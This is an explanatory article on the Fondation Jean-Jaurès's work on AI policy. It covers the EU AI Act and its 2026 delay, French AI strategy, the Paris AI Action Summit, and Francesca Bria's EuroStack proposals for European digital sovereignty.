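# Fondation Jean-Jaurès on AI regulation: the EU AI Act and French policy

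## What is the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, and how does it work on AI?

The Fondation Jean-Jaurès is a French think tank associated with the Socialist Party, the historic party of the French centre-left. It is named after Jean Jaurès, the socialist leader assassinated in 1914. The foundation publishes on most areas of French government policy, from access to doctors to the ownership of farmland, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of its work. Its texts on AI are mainly about how Europe and France should regulate the technology, how far they can safely depend on foreign suppliers, and what parliaments, public services and universities should do with it.

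### Party ties and money

Pierre Mauroy, prime minister under François Mitterrand in the early 1980s, was the foundation's first president. He founded it in 1992 with Laurent Azoulai, Michel Debout and Henri Nallet, who later succeeded him, according to On Think Tanks' directory entry *Fondation Jean Jaures*. The current president is Jean-Marc Ayrault, also a former prime minister, according to the imprint of an August 2026 report (Fondation Jean-Jaurès, 2026). *Jean-Marc Ayrault*, an undated profile from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), lists him as secretary general. FEPS is a centre-left European think tank in Brussels that publishes with the foundation. Laurent Cohen and Jérémie Peltier direct the foundation's series of reports, and On Think Tanks lists them as its leaders in 2025.

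The foundation calls itself independent, European and social democratic, and the directory records no institutional affiliation. *Nos partenaires* (2026), a page on the Socialist Party's website, nevertheless lists the foundation among the organisations that back the party, alongside the Young Socialists and the Party of European Socialists. The foundation and the party also have people in common. Ayrault joined the party at 21 and led its deputies before becoming prime minister in 2012. In July 2026 the foundation published *Souvenirs pour demain* (2026) by Boris Vallaud, the head of the Socialist deputies in the National Assembly.

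The foundation is not the Socialist Party's research department. The party launched its own think tank, Noûs, on 8 June 2026, as Deleurence (2026) reported in *En invitant Didier Lallement, le PS « Noûs » perd*, an article for the weekly *Politis*. The foundation's publications on AI may well reach Socialist politicians, but do not commit them to anything.

The French state has recognised the Fondation Jean-Jaurès as a body of public utility since 1992, a legal status that lets it receive gifts and bequests. Tax relief reduces the cost of a €100 gift to €34 for an individual who pays income tax. The foundation's charter on patronage, the *Charte du mécénat* (2026), limits patrons' combined contributions to half of its total resources in a year, and any single patron's to 5%. Patrons may lend their expertise, but the charter bars them from influencing the content of the foundation's work or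 the direction of its proposals. The foundation must publish patrons' names and the total they give, and it must disclose a patron's status whenever that patron helps write a publication or organise an event.

These ceilings and promises limit the foundation's dependence on funders but don't show how large it is. The last rule matters most for AI, because technology companies have an obvious interest in what a think tank proposes on regulation. Under the charter, a company that gave money and also helped to draft a note would have to be named in it as a patron.

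### Formats, and whose views they carry

The foundation sorts its written work into notes, surveys, and essays and books. It also issues longer reports and studies, runs public events, and records videos and podcasts. Notes are short and often have a single author. Teams produce surveys such as the *Baromètre du pouvoir de vivre 2026*, which looks at hardship in food, housing, health and work. The foundation co-publishes some of its books with L'Aube.

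Little of the foundation's work is about AI. The back pages of its July and August reports list sixteen reports and studies published between March and July 2026. One is about AI, and the others cover subjects such as shopping centres, electric bicycles and the image of the far-right leader Jordan Bardella.

A signed text mostly reflects its author's opinion. The August report, for example, is written in the first person by a former local councillor, who looks back on his time in office and says which ideas on the left he personally contests. But the foundation chooses what to publish, says its report series exists to bring forth "propositions audacieuses" (bold proposals), and refers to the proposals as its own in its charter. A recommendation in a signed note is therefore best read as the view of the person who signed it, which the foundation thought worth putting before its readers. If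 several authors who work separately recommend the same thing, that is some evidence of the foundation's own position.

### The observatory and the texts on AI

The foundation does part of its work through "observatories", standing groups that each follow one field. The Observatoire de la tech et du numérique, which has François Backman as one of its directors, covers tech and digital affairs. It publishes a series of numbered "acts". Act XIV, *L'IA est bel et bien entrée dans l'atelier des mondes académiques*, appeared on 13 November 2026. It is a note on AI in academic research by Étienne Cazin, who runs a regional centre in the international affairs department of the university Sciences Po.

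Act XIV opens with a short introduction by Backman, who explains that many researchers now write with AI and not all of them admit it. She then poses questions to the guest, Cazin, who wrote the analysis that follows. The observatory thus acts as an editor that commissions people with direct experience of a field, and its own outlook shows most in the questions it chooses. Here Backman asks what becomes of a researcher's freedom in a world of algorithms that are "essentiellement anglo-saxons". This worry about dependence on English-speaking countries is also common in the European debate on digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or of Europe to choose, run and govern the digital technology it relies on.

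Three other texts on AI came by different routes.

- In March 2026 FEPS and the foundation brought out *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, a policy brief by Francesca Bria.
- In April 2026 came the one AI title among the sixteen: Bourgoin-Verdier, Bouligny and colleagues (2026), in *Une feuille de route pour intégrer l'IA au travail parlementaire*, set out a roadmap for using AI in the work of parliament.
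- *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle* is a report on AI in public services.

The parliamentary study shows how loosely the work is organised. Its coordinator, Théo Bourgoin-Verdier, is a digital transformation consultant who co-directs the foundation's observatory on Europe, a different group from Backman's. Two of his co-authors are former parliamentary assistants and vice-presidents of an association of such assistants. Another is also a digital consultant, and a Paris city councillor wrote the afterword. They know from the inside the institution they want to change, but the consultants make their living helping organisations adopt digital tools, which is relevant when they recommend adoption.

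### What the FEPS label means

FEPS works with national political foundations across Europe, and Ayrault represents the Fondation Jean-Jaurès at FEPS. The partnership's work is mostly about foreign policy, as FEPS's catalogue page *Fondation Jean-Jaurès* shows. Apart from Bria's brief, the publications of spring and summer 2026 cover the war in Ukraine, Gaza, and energy cooperation between the EU and North Africa. In October FEPS added a study of cooperation in the Western Balkans. The joint events are also mostly about foreign policy and include expert meetings in Cape Town, Podgorica and Chișinău.

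FEPS lists all these works as publications "by" the foundation but does not say what a partner contributes, which could be money, editing, a venue, contacts or some of the writing. The label shows that both institutions were willing to put their names to the text, but not that the foundation's staff wrote the argument or that its board adopted each recommendation. Bria's proposals are therefore best credited to Bria, with FEPS as publisher and the foundation as partner.

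### The law in the background: the EU AI Act

France is subject to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its general date of application is 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment, the digital omnibus on AI, to simplify the law and delay parts of it. What follows describes the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

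The EU AI Act's rules get stricter as the possible harm to society grows, according to the Parlement européen's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). The same technology can therefore face a ban, heavy duties or almost no duties, depending on its use. The law doesn't cover research or systems for purely military or defence purposes.

The top category covers practices that the Act prohibits. No one may use AI to manipulate people's behaviour or to exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty. The Act bans social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment. It also bans predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Systems may not use biometric data, such as a face, to sort people by race, religion or sexual orientation, and no one may collect facial images en masse from the internet to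 build recognition databases. Police may not run live facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a real terrorist threat, or to identify suspects in crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The Act's next tier after banned uses is high-risk systems, which it allows under strict duties. These include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas or electricity, tools that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits, tools that set the price of life and health insurance, systems meant to influence how people vote, and recruitment software. *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle* notes that many French public bodies have used AI for years, including in recruitment, water management, road traffic and chatbots. Recruitment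 is a high-risk use, and water and traffic systems are high-risk where the AI serves as a safety component. For an ordinary chatbot, the Act requires only that people be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. It also requires clear labels on deepfakes, which are artificial or manipulated images, sound and video.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because one model can end up inside thousands of products. Their providers must respect EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most powerful models, which could cause harm on a large scale ("systemic risk"), must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The regulation presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

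Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one job and buys software that ranks them. The Act allows this unless the software does something on the banned list, such as guessing a candidate's religion from a photograph. But filtering applications and evaluating candidates are both on the high-risk list, and because the software profiles individuals, its maker cannot avoid that classification by arguing that it performs a minor technical task.

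Most of the burden then falls on the maker. Before selling the product it must

- identify the risks and reduce them;
- examine the training data for bias, which matters a good deal if the data are a firm's past hiring decisions;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- design the tool so that a person can understand its output and overrule it;
- check that it meets the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database.

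The employer must also follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell candidates that it is using such a system on them. A rejected candidate can ask for an explanation of the software's role if the decision was based on its output and significantly affected them. If the employer is a town hall, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts using the system, and register that use. If the software runs on someone else's general-purpose model, the provider of that model is responsible for the duties that apply to the model itself. These rules govern how people build and supervise the ranking, but they do not guarantee that the best candidate comes first. A complaint about discrimination would still go through equality law.

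Enforcement is split between an AI Office inside the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which police most other uses. A board of member states' representatives coordinates them, a panel of independent scientists supports enforcement, and an advisory forum lets companies and civil society give their views.

The fines depend on the offence. Article 99 of the regulation sets these maximums, and for large companies the higher of the two figures applies:

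| Offence | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using a prohibited practice | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaching most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million | 3% |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |

A software maker with a turnover of €2 billion that ignored the high-risk rules would risk a fine of up to €60 million, since 3% of its turnover exceeds the fixed €15 million. The lower figure applies to small firms and start-ups, so one with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €300,000 for the same breach. Providers of general-purpose models risk up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and the Commission imposes these fines.

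## What has it said about the AI Act, French AI strategy and the Paris summit?

The foundation's position on these subjects is unclear. Limited searches found no foundation text on the AI Act negotiations or the Paris AI Action Summit. The searches did not cover the foundation's events or look separately for texts on the French national AI strategy and the digital omnibus, so it may well have spoken on any of the four. The views of Socialist members of the European Parliament and FEPS cannot be taken as the foundation's. Émilie Agnoux, an associate expert of the foundation, and Johan Theuret come closest to a general stance in their introduction to *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle*. They describe AI as full of promise but also of questions and even risks, a view broad enough for most people on either side of these disputes to accept.

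### The AI Act negotiations

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product safety law. A year earlier its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said that AI systems able to interfere with citizens' rights should pass tests before sale, as cars, cosmetics and toys do. De Cooman (2024), in *La construction du Règlement UE sur l'intelligence artificielle*, quotes the remark and asks whether the Act is just another product safety law. The comparison works best for a product with a known use. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for companies that build such models.

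France, Germany and Italy resisted stricter rules for AI models in November 2023, a few weeks before the talks were due to end. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the models themselves to "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. France had a company to protect in Mistral AI, which was founded in Paris that spring and was building models to compete with those of OpenAI and Google. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and campaigning against the stricter rules.

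One argument against regulating the models themselves was that young companies have to pay for compliance before they have much revenue, while large ones can absorb the expense. Another was that harm depends on how a model is used. The same model can draft a recipe or rank job applicants, and only the second use needs much supervision.

Opponents thought the exemption would hurt the firms it was meant to help. Shrishak (2023) argued in a Euronews opinion piece that it would let the existing American companies dominate. If a model's developer has no duties, a European firm that builds recruitment software on the model must answer for flaws it cannot inspect. Fourteen AI specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), warned more broadly in *Le Monde* that giving up on ambitious rules would weaken Europe's historic position (*Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence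 artificielle*). Both camps claimed to be defending European industry, but supporters of the exemption had in mind the handful of European firms that train large models, while opponents were thinking of the many that use them.

The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. It set duties for providers of all general-purpose models and stricter duties for providers of the most powerful ones. Open-source models were exempt from some of the paperwork unless they fell into the most powerful class. The compromise kept a weaker version of the French idea of a code. Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties themselves are binding and backed by fines. The models that Mistral had released by then fell below the computing threshold for the most powerful class.

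Three days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Vie-publique's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024) records that France nevertheless joined the other member states in approving the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. This was awkward for anyone who had defended the company as Europe's alternative to American technology, though it does not refute the argument about costs.

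De Cooman calls the result a regulatory "pot-pourri", produced by a Commission concerned with the market, a Council concerned with national security and a Parliament concerned with fundamental rights. He notes that private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards that define the Act's requirements in practice, and that manufacturers mostly check their own compliance. He also notes that the Act stops member states from adopting stricter rules of their own, except to protect workers. A French government that wanted tougher rules on AI in insurance, for example, would have to get them adopted at EU level, but it could act alone to protect workers.

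### The French national AI strategy

France began its national AI strategy in 2018, after a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament. The first phase was mainly about research. The state promised about €1.5 billion, created four research institutes and built a supercomputer, Jean Zay. The second phase, announced in late 2021, focused on training and companies' use of AI. The third, which began in February 2025, is meant to spread AI through the economy and the administration and build the computing infrastructure for it. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, put the strategy's cost at €2.4 billion in a 2026 report.

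The government's AI commission wanted far more. Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, and in March 2024 it made 25 recommendations, with a price tag of about €5 billion a year for five years. One year of that would have cost twice as much as the Senate's figure for the whole strategy. The commission proposed

- a €10 billion fund for AI companies and for the conversion of existing firms;
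- training in AI across higher education, and for people already in work;
- more computing power in France and Europe;
- easier access to personal data, including health data, with a new mandate for the data protection authority, the CNIL, that would make innovation one of its aims;
- higher pay and less paperwork for public researchers in AI.

The economic case rested on growth, with the commission estimating that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to France's annual output after ten years. It based this estimate on what happened after electricity and computers were introduced, so the figures are reliable only if AI has similar effects. The report also said that France would have to adopt AI quickly to achieve these gains. The speed of adoption depends partly on policy and partly on whether firms find the technology useful.

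The data proposals are the contentious part for anyone who puts protection first. Prior authorisation slows medical research, sometimes badly, but it also lets a regulator object before a hospital shares its records. The commission's membership gave some reason for caution too. Its members included Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, Cédric O, researchers from Meta and Google, the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier of the CFDT, and several academics. The commission needed people from industry because they know things about computing costs that civil servants don't, but it was also advising the state on subsidies and rules that would affect its members' employers.

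The Sénat warns that shortages of electricity and equipment could slow AI deployment, and that the largest cloud companies could shut competitors out of the market.

### The Paris AI Action Summit

Bouverot later organised the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 as Macron's special envoy, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* identifies her in that role. France and India co-chaired the summit, the third in a series that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain with a meeting on the safety of the most advanced models.

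Investment took up much of the attention in Paris. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, mostly for data centres. The United Arab Emirates accounted for €30 billion to €50 billion of it and the Canadian investor Brookfield for €20 billion. Von der Leyen presented a European plan to mobilise €200 billion, of which €20 billion would go to very large computing sites. The French total adds up what investors said they intended to spend over several years. It is about 45 times the Senate's figure for the national strategy, but that figure is a cost to the state, so the two aren't really comparable.

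In his speech at the end of the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) presented France's low-carbon electricity as its great advantage, answering President Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". He also promised simpler rules and faster procedures, modelled on the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, and said that Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world.

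The final text was much less concrete. The summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) calls for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and for attention to jobs, energy use and market concentration, but it creates no binding duties. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the declaration, and Santucci (2025) counts 61 signatory countries, including China, in *Paris AI Action Summit*.

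The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) observed that even the declaration's mild language on the need for cooperation went too far for the US government. The British government objected for almost the opposite reason, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

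Many people who work on AI safety were disappointed. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Santucci regretted that the major countries had shown no will to acknowledge the legacy of the earlier meetings. This is a little harsh, since the declaration praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but it adds nothing to those commitments. Companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris meeting faced no consequence there if they had not done so.

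The Commission also pulled back from regulation. On the summit's second day, it announced that it was withdrawing its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue. Member states had shown little enthusiasm for the directive, so the summit probably didn't cause the withdrawal, but the timing fitted the wider move away from regulation. The ECFR, by contrast, concluded from the summit that the real problem was the lack of common rules and that Europe should be bold enough to set them.

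### The digital omnibus and the new timetable

When the AI Act entered into force, Ho-Dac (2024) explained in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* that public and private organisations would have to comply in stages. The bans took effect first, in February 2025, and most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026.

But CEN and CENELEC fell behind with the standards. A company can comply without them, but it has to work out for itself what counts as, say, adequate human oversight of a hiring tool, and hope the authorities agree. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules.

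The Commission responded with the digital omnibus on AI, set out in its *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2025). Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started once standards and other guidance were available, or by final deadlines if they were not. It would also have ended companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and given the AI Office more of the supervision. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to replace the conditional start with fixed dates and to add a ban on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent.

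| Rules | Start date in the 2024 law | Start date after the 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
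| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Therefore, 2 August 2026 still mattered, but mostly for model developers and for transparency. Euronews' *Les nouvelles règles de l'UE sur l'IA entrent en vigueur* (2026) highlighted these changes that day. Image, sound and text generators already on the market got a few more months to add machine-readable marks to their output.

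Supporters of the delay can fairly say that duties protect no one if nobody knows how to meet them, and that they weigh most on small firms without a legal department. But more than 120 civil society groups described the Commission's wider digital package, which included the AI amendment, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Six months before the proposal, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that Europe's turn towards deregulation risked eroding democratic oversight. It recommended keeping strict standards alongside an aggressive industrial policy, including investment in infrastructure and support for European AI companies.

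If an employer buys software to rank 400 applicants, the AI Act will not require the software's maker to examine its training data for bias, or the employer to tell candidates about the tool, until December 2027. Candidates keep their rights under equality and data protection law, but they may find it hard to prove discrimination by a system that nobody had to document. The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years outside those rules.

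## What does it propose for European digital sovereignty?

The Fondation Jean-Jaurès has co-published a very ambitious plan for European digital sovereignty, and has also published a note by Sébastien Lescop, who runs a French cloud company and distrusts big announcements. Bria (2026) sets out the plan in *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, a policy brief that FEPS published with the foundation and five other organisations. Francesca Bria is an innovation economist who leads the EuroStack initiative at Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, so she is arguing for a programme she helped design.

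### What Bria means by sovereignty

Bria argues that a state's ability to govern itself once depended on territory, armies and trade, and now increasingly depends on who owns and governs the "digital stack". This stack consists of the layers of technology from chips, through cloud computing (renting storage and processing power in someone else's data centres) and networks, up to algorithms.

She thinks countries can become more sovereign together by sharing technology that none of them could afford alone. She calls it "neither feasible nor desirable" for Europe to make everything itself.

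French official bodies use a narrower definition. The Court of Auditors defines digital sovereignty as a state's mastery of digital technologies and the law that applies to them, so that it can still judge, decide and act for itself. CIANum's *Souveraineté numérique*, a report by the French council on AI and digital affairs, quotes this definition and adds practical tests, such as whether a user can change supplier without losing data or paying a prohibitive price. Bria puts more weight on ownership. She would see a ministry that used an American cloud as dependent even if it could leave within a month, while the council would see it as fairly free.

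### The evidence of dependence

Bria writes that a few mostly American companies, the "hyperscalers", control the vast majority of the world's cloud infrastructure, and that the chip industry relies on a handful of sites, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The brief contains few market-share figures.

Three American companies hold two-thirds of the European cloud market, according to SKEMA Publika (2026), a French business school's think tank. CIANum puts French dependence at 80% to 90% for software and cloud services, in a national IT market worth €150 billion to €180 billion a year. In November, Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reported that European buyers were turning more to local providers but that Amazon, Microsoft and Google still dominated.

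Bria needs cases in which somebody has used a large market share as leverage, because the share is not dangerous in itself. She gives three and slightly overstates each.

- She writes that Microsoft blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court, though it acknowledges that the prosecutor was cut off from them.
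- She cites Denmark's decision to phase out Microsoft services "for government use". The 2025 decision was mainly about office software at one ministry, the one for digital affairs.
- She says the US Cloud Act makes American companies hand over data wherever they store it. The law does reach data held abroad, but the authorities need a warrant or another legal order, and companies can contest it.

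The court's case is still the strongest example. A prosecutor who loses his email because of a foreign government's sanctions has a serious problem, whoever closed the account. His case shows that a cut-off can happen, but one case is weak evidence of how likely it is for a French hospital or tax office.

For evidence about chips, Bria relies more on American policy than on particular incidents. In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, an alliance to organise the supply of minerals, chips and data centres. According to her, the EU has only guest status in it.

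### Why she thinks regulation is not enough

Bria admires Europe's digital laws, including the AI Act, and thinks other countries could adapt them. But a law can only set the terms on which a company sells in Europe. It doesn't create another supplier if that company leaves or its government orders it to stop selling there.

Dependence also makes the laws harder to enforce. In December 2025 the United States imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Bria takes this as a warning that Europe will face retaliation if it regulates American platforms. She wants Europe to build enough technology of its own to withstand the pressure, rather than weaken its rules. She calls this effort EuroStack.

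| Layer | The dependence Bria describes | What she wants Europe to build |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few manufacturing sites, and American export controls | Alliances for chips and raw materials |
| Cloud | Mostly American providers | European cloud services and secure networks |
| Data | Foreign platforms that collect data and profit from it | Shared data spaces that protect privacy |
| AI computing and models | Training that needs more money, energy and hardware than most countries have | Public computing centres, called AI factories, and open-source models |
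| Public digital services | Proprietary systems that are hard to leave | Open standards and public systems for identity and payments |

AI models get the least attention. Bria mostly assumes that whoever has the computing power will have the models, but she mentions one exception, the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 model reportedly took less than $6 million of computing to train, which she takes as a sign that clever methods can partly make up for scarce chips. That figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and hardware purchases. DeepSeek also trained on chips from the American company Nvidia, so its success is weak evidence that Europe could do without them.

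### The "new multilateralism"

Bria wants multilateralism to include states sharing infrastructure, as well as the usual practice of making rules together in institutions such as the United Nations. Her models include Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank runs and the country's banks connect to, and India's public identity and payment systems. Europe would help build such systems with other countries, which could then avoid choosing between American and Chinese suppliers.

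Bria names as partners India, Brazil, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and Latin American countries, with Canada, Australia and Singapore as democratic allies. Europe would keep cooperating with the United States and China where interests coincide. By her own list, Australia and Singapore also belong to Pax Silica, as does the Netherlands, an EU member state that is home to the most important maker of chipmaking machines. These governments may well want to belong to both groups, and she doesn't explain what Europe would offer them to prefer hers.

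Most of Bria's institutional proposals concern coordination. The European Commission would set up a unit to align investment at home with partnerships abroad. A European Council-level task force would bring together national digital ministries and the EU's diplomatic service. A new board, modelled on the existing one for semiconductors, would coordinate investment priorities and monitor progress. Each member state would write its own strategy within the common framework. Bria rightly complains that too many departments share responsibility for digital policy, but three more bodies could make this worse, and she doesn't say which of them would have final authority.

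Abroad, she wants the EU to take several early steps:

- sign digital partnerships with at least three priority partners, such as India, Brazil and an African regional body;
- open a pilot facility, possibly in Bologna, that gives at least five developing countries computing power for climate models;
- launch a coalition for shared digital infrastructure with at least ten countries from outside the EU;
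- propose a global framework for AI governance in the UN's new annual dialogue on the subject, covering the transparency of algorithms, access to computing power and fundamental rights.

The money for partnerships would come largely from existing programmes. Global Gateway, the EU's investment plan for partner countries, aims to raise €300 billion in public and private money between 2021 and 2027, about half of it for Africa. The EU's main instrument for foreign aid has €79.5 billion for the same period. These sums overlap, since Global Gateway draws on the aid budget, and the period ends next year. Bria therefore asks for dedicated lines in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

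Bria also argues that mining projects for chip materials should not go ahead without genuine engagement with local communities and a study of the effects on water, and that European finance should depend on respect for Indigenous peoples' rights. These conditions would probably slow the supply of materials that the rest of the plan needs. She accepts this because she thinks sovereignty built on exploiting other countries would contradict itself.

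### A ministry chooses a cloud

Suppose a French ministry wants to use AI to summarise appeals from people whose disability benefit claims it has rejected. The files contain health data, and the ministry has to rent cloud servers to run the model.

It could take a standard American service with a data centre near Paris, but the data would still be within reach of American law because the Cloud Act applies to the company. The Court of Auditors mentioned this law when it presented its report on the state's IT systems to the Assemblée nationale. Encryption helps less here than with stored files, since a model normally has to work on readable text.

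American providers also sell "sovereign" versions of their clouds. Journal du Net's *Comparatif* (2026) found that the term covers very different arrangements. Sometimes the American company's European subsidiary runs the service, and in other cases a European company runs American software under licence. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence group Thales, runs Google's software this way. In December 2025 it obtained SecNumCloud, a security label from the French cybersecurity agency that requires protection against non-European laws. This arrangement protects well against a demand for data but less well against a cut-off of American technology, because S3NS would still need Google's updates.

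The last option is a French provider that has the same label and its own platform. It could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use. The American government could not directly order this provider to hand over files or stop work. But the ministry might pay more, and it could not use American-owned models that aren't available to download.

Bria's argument points towards the French provider, since she wants trusted clouds that use open standards and don't lock customers in. But she doesn't propose a public purchasing rule that would settle the choice. If the French bid were €2.6 million a year and the American one €2 million, the ministry would have to decide whether protection was worth an extra €600,000 a year. That depends on what would happen if the service stopped. An interruption would matter more for appeals, which have legal deadlines, than for a tool that drafts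 press releases, which could be down for a month without much harm.

Officials need criteria for this sort of judgement, and the *Franco-German Joint Paper* (2026) on digital sovereignty aims to provide some that organisations could use voluntarily to assess their own weak points. A general preference for European suppliers would be simpler, but Chimits, Lebaudy and Vauchelle (2026) say in *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* that taboos surround the subject.

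### Cost, chips and weak suppliers

Bria expects the work inside Europe to cost "hundreds of billions of euros over the coming decade". She would combine public money with private capital and give the European Investment Bank a central role, but she doesn't say how much each source would contribute. Even €300 billion would mean €30 billion a year, roughly a sixth of the EU's annual budget, and she acknowledges that the same money is also needed for defence, climate and welfare.

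The Court of Auditors has called absolute sovereignty costly and counterproductive. Bria rejects it too, but she wants to build at every layer and gives no order of priority, which is harder to defend. Puel (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, argues for selective sovereignty as a middle way between the illusion of total independence and resignation to vassalage. CIANum would start with the lower layers, the basic infrastructure on which other services run. Either approach would be easier to finance than Bria's, but could target the wrong layer.

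In his note for the foundation, Lescop also wants Europe to choose what to protect and what to build before it imitates the hyperscalers. The note's title refers to a frog and a hummingbird, and the frog stands for a Europe that tries to resemble the digital giants without mastering the foundations. According to Cloud Temple, the company he runs, Lescop criticises labels that no longer reflect reality and political announcements with no industrial substance. In Cloud Temple's *Infrastructure*, he calls the cloud "the new rail network for our societies".

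His company would profit if ministries took this advice, so independent support matters. Two researchers from the AI Now Institute, which does not sell cloud services, support the link between cloud and AI. They argue in Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* (2026) that sovereignty in AI is impossible without sovereignty in the cloud, and they criticise the EU for treating the two as separate markets.

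A European cloud would still need foreign hardware. Fondation Concorde's *La Lettre de Concorde* (2026) points out that infrastructure on European soil relies on largely non-European supply chains for data centres, computing equipment and chips. Bria also complains that the EU's trade deal with the United States involves buying around $40 billion of Nvidia's AI chips. She proposes chip alliances, which would take years to produce anything. Foreign ownership is also a problem for data centres, since much of the investment Macron announced at the Paris summit was to come from the Emirates and Canada.

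An American order could stop a cloud service overnight, but chips already installed in a French data centre would go on working for years. A French cloud running on Nvidia chips would therefore give the ministry in the example real protection. The ministry would have trouble only when the cloud needed to add or replace chips.

Bria answers least well the objection that Europe could end up subsidising weak suppliers. In 2012 the French state invested in two rival cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy, which never found enough customers, and telecoms groups eventually absorbed them. CIANum describes today's French suppliers as fragmented and not very competitive. A separate industry group, also called Eurostack, told the Assemblée nationale that Europe must stop being a "digital colony" and supply its own customers again, but European suppliers have an obvious interest in saying so.

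Guaranteed orders might give these firms the scale they lack, or might remove their need to improve. Bria asks that public investment avoid lock-in. This would help if buyers enforced it, because a ministry that can easily move its data can also leave a bad French supplier. She sets no performance targets or end date for support.

Buhler (2026) writes in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* that Europe's dependence was painless and accepted for a long time. This makes it hard to undo, since a generation of officials and engineers has learned to work with American tools.

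### The case for digital commons

CIANum proposes digital commons, a more modest plan than EuroStack. These are resources, such as software or data, that a community produces and manages and that others may reuse, such as OpenStreetMap, the map that volunteers maintain. The council argues that neither the state nor companies can build all the alternatives alone, and that commons would let them share the work. No single owner could then change the terms of use.

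Its report recommends a "Digital Commons Factory" (ActuIA's translation), a national inventory of existing software components, and a public label for ready-made products. A dedicated fund, under a future public authority called Ariane, would pay for maintenance as well as development. Public purchasing would follow the principle of "public money, public code and public governance". At European level, the council wants a common fund and compulsory open standards.

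Bria also supports commons and open standards, but she extends the idea to computing power, which she calls a global public good. That description fits software, which another user can copy at almost no cost, but not computing power, because nobody else can use a chip during the hour a climate laboratory in Kenya is using it. The brief doesn't include the rationing rules or annual funding that her facility for developing countries would need.

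The council is also more candid about conflict between the state and French companies. Since 2024 the government has been rolling out its own office software, La Suite Numérique, and some French firms have accused the state of taking their place. The council thinks the state underestimated how hard it is to organise a market while also being one of its main users. A programme on the scale of EuroStack would probably provoke the same complaint in many more countries.

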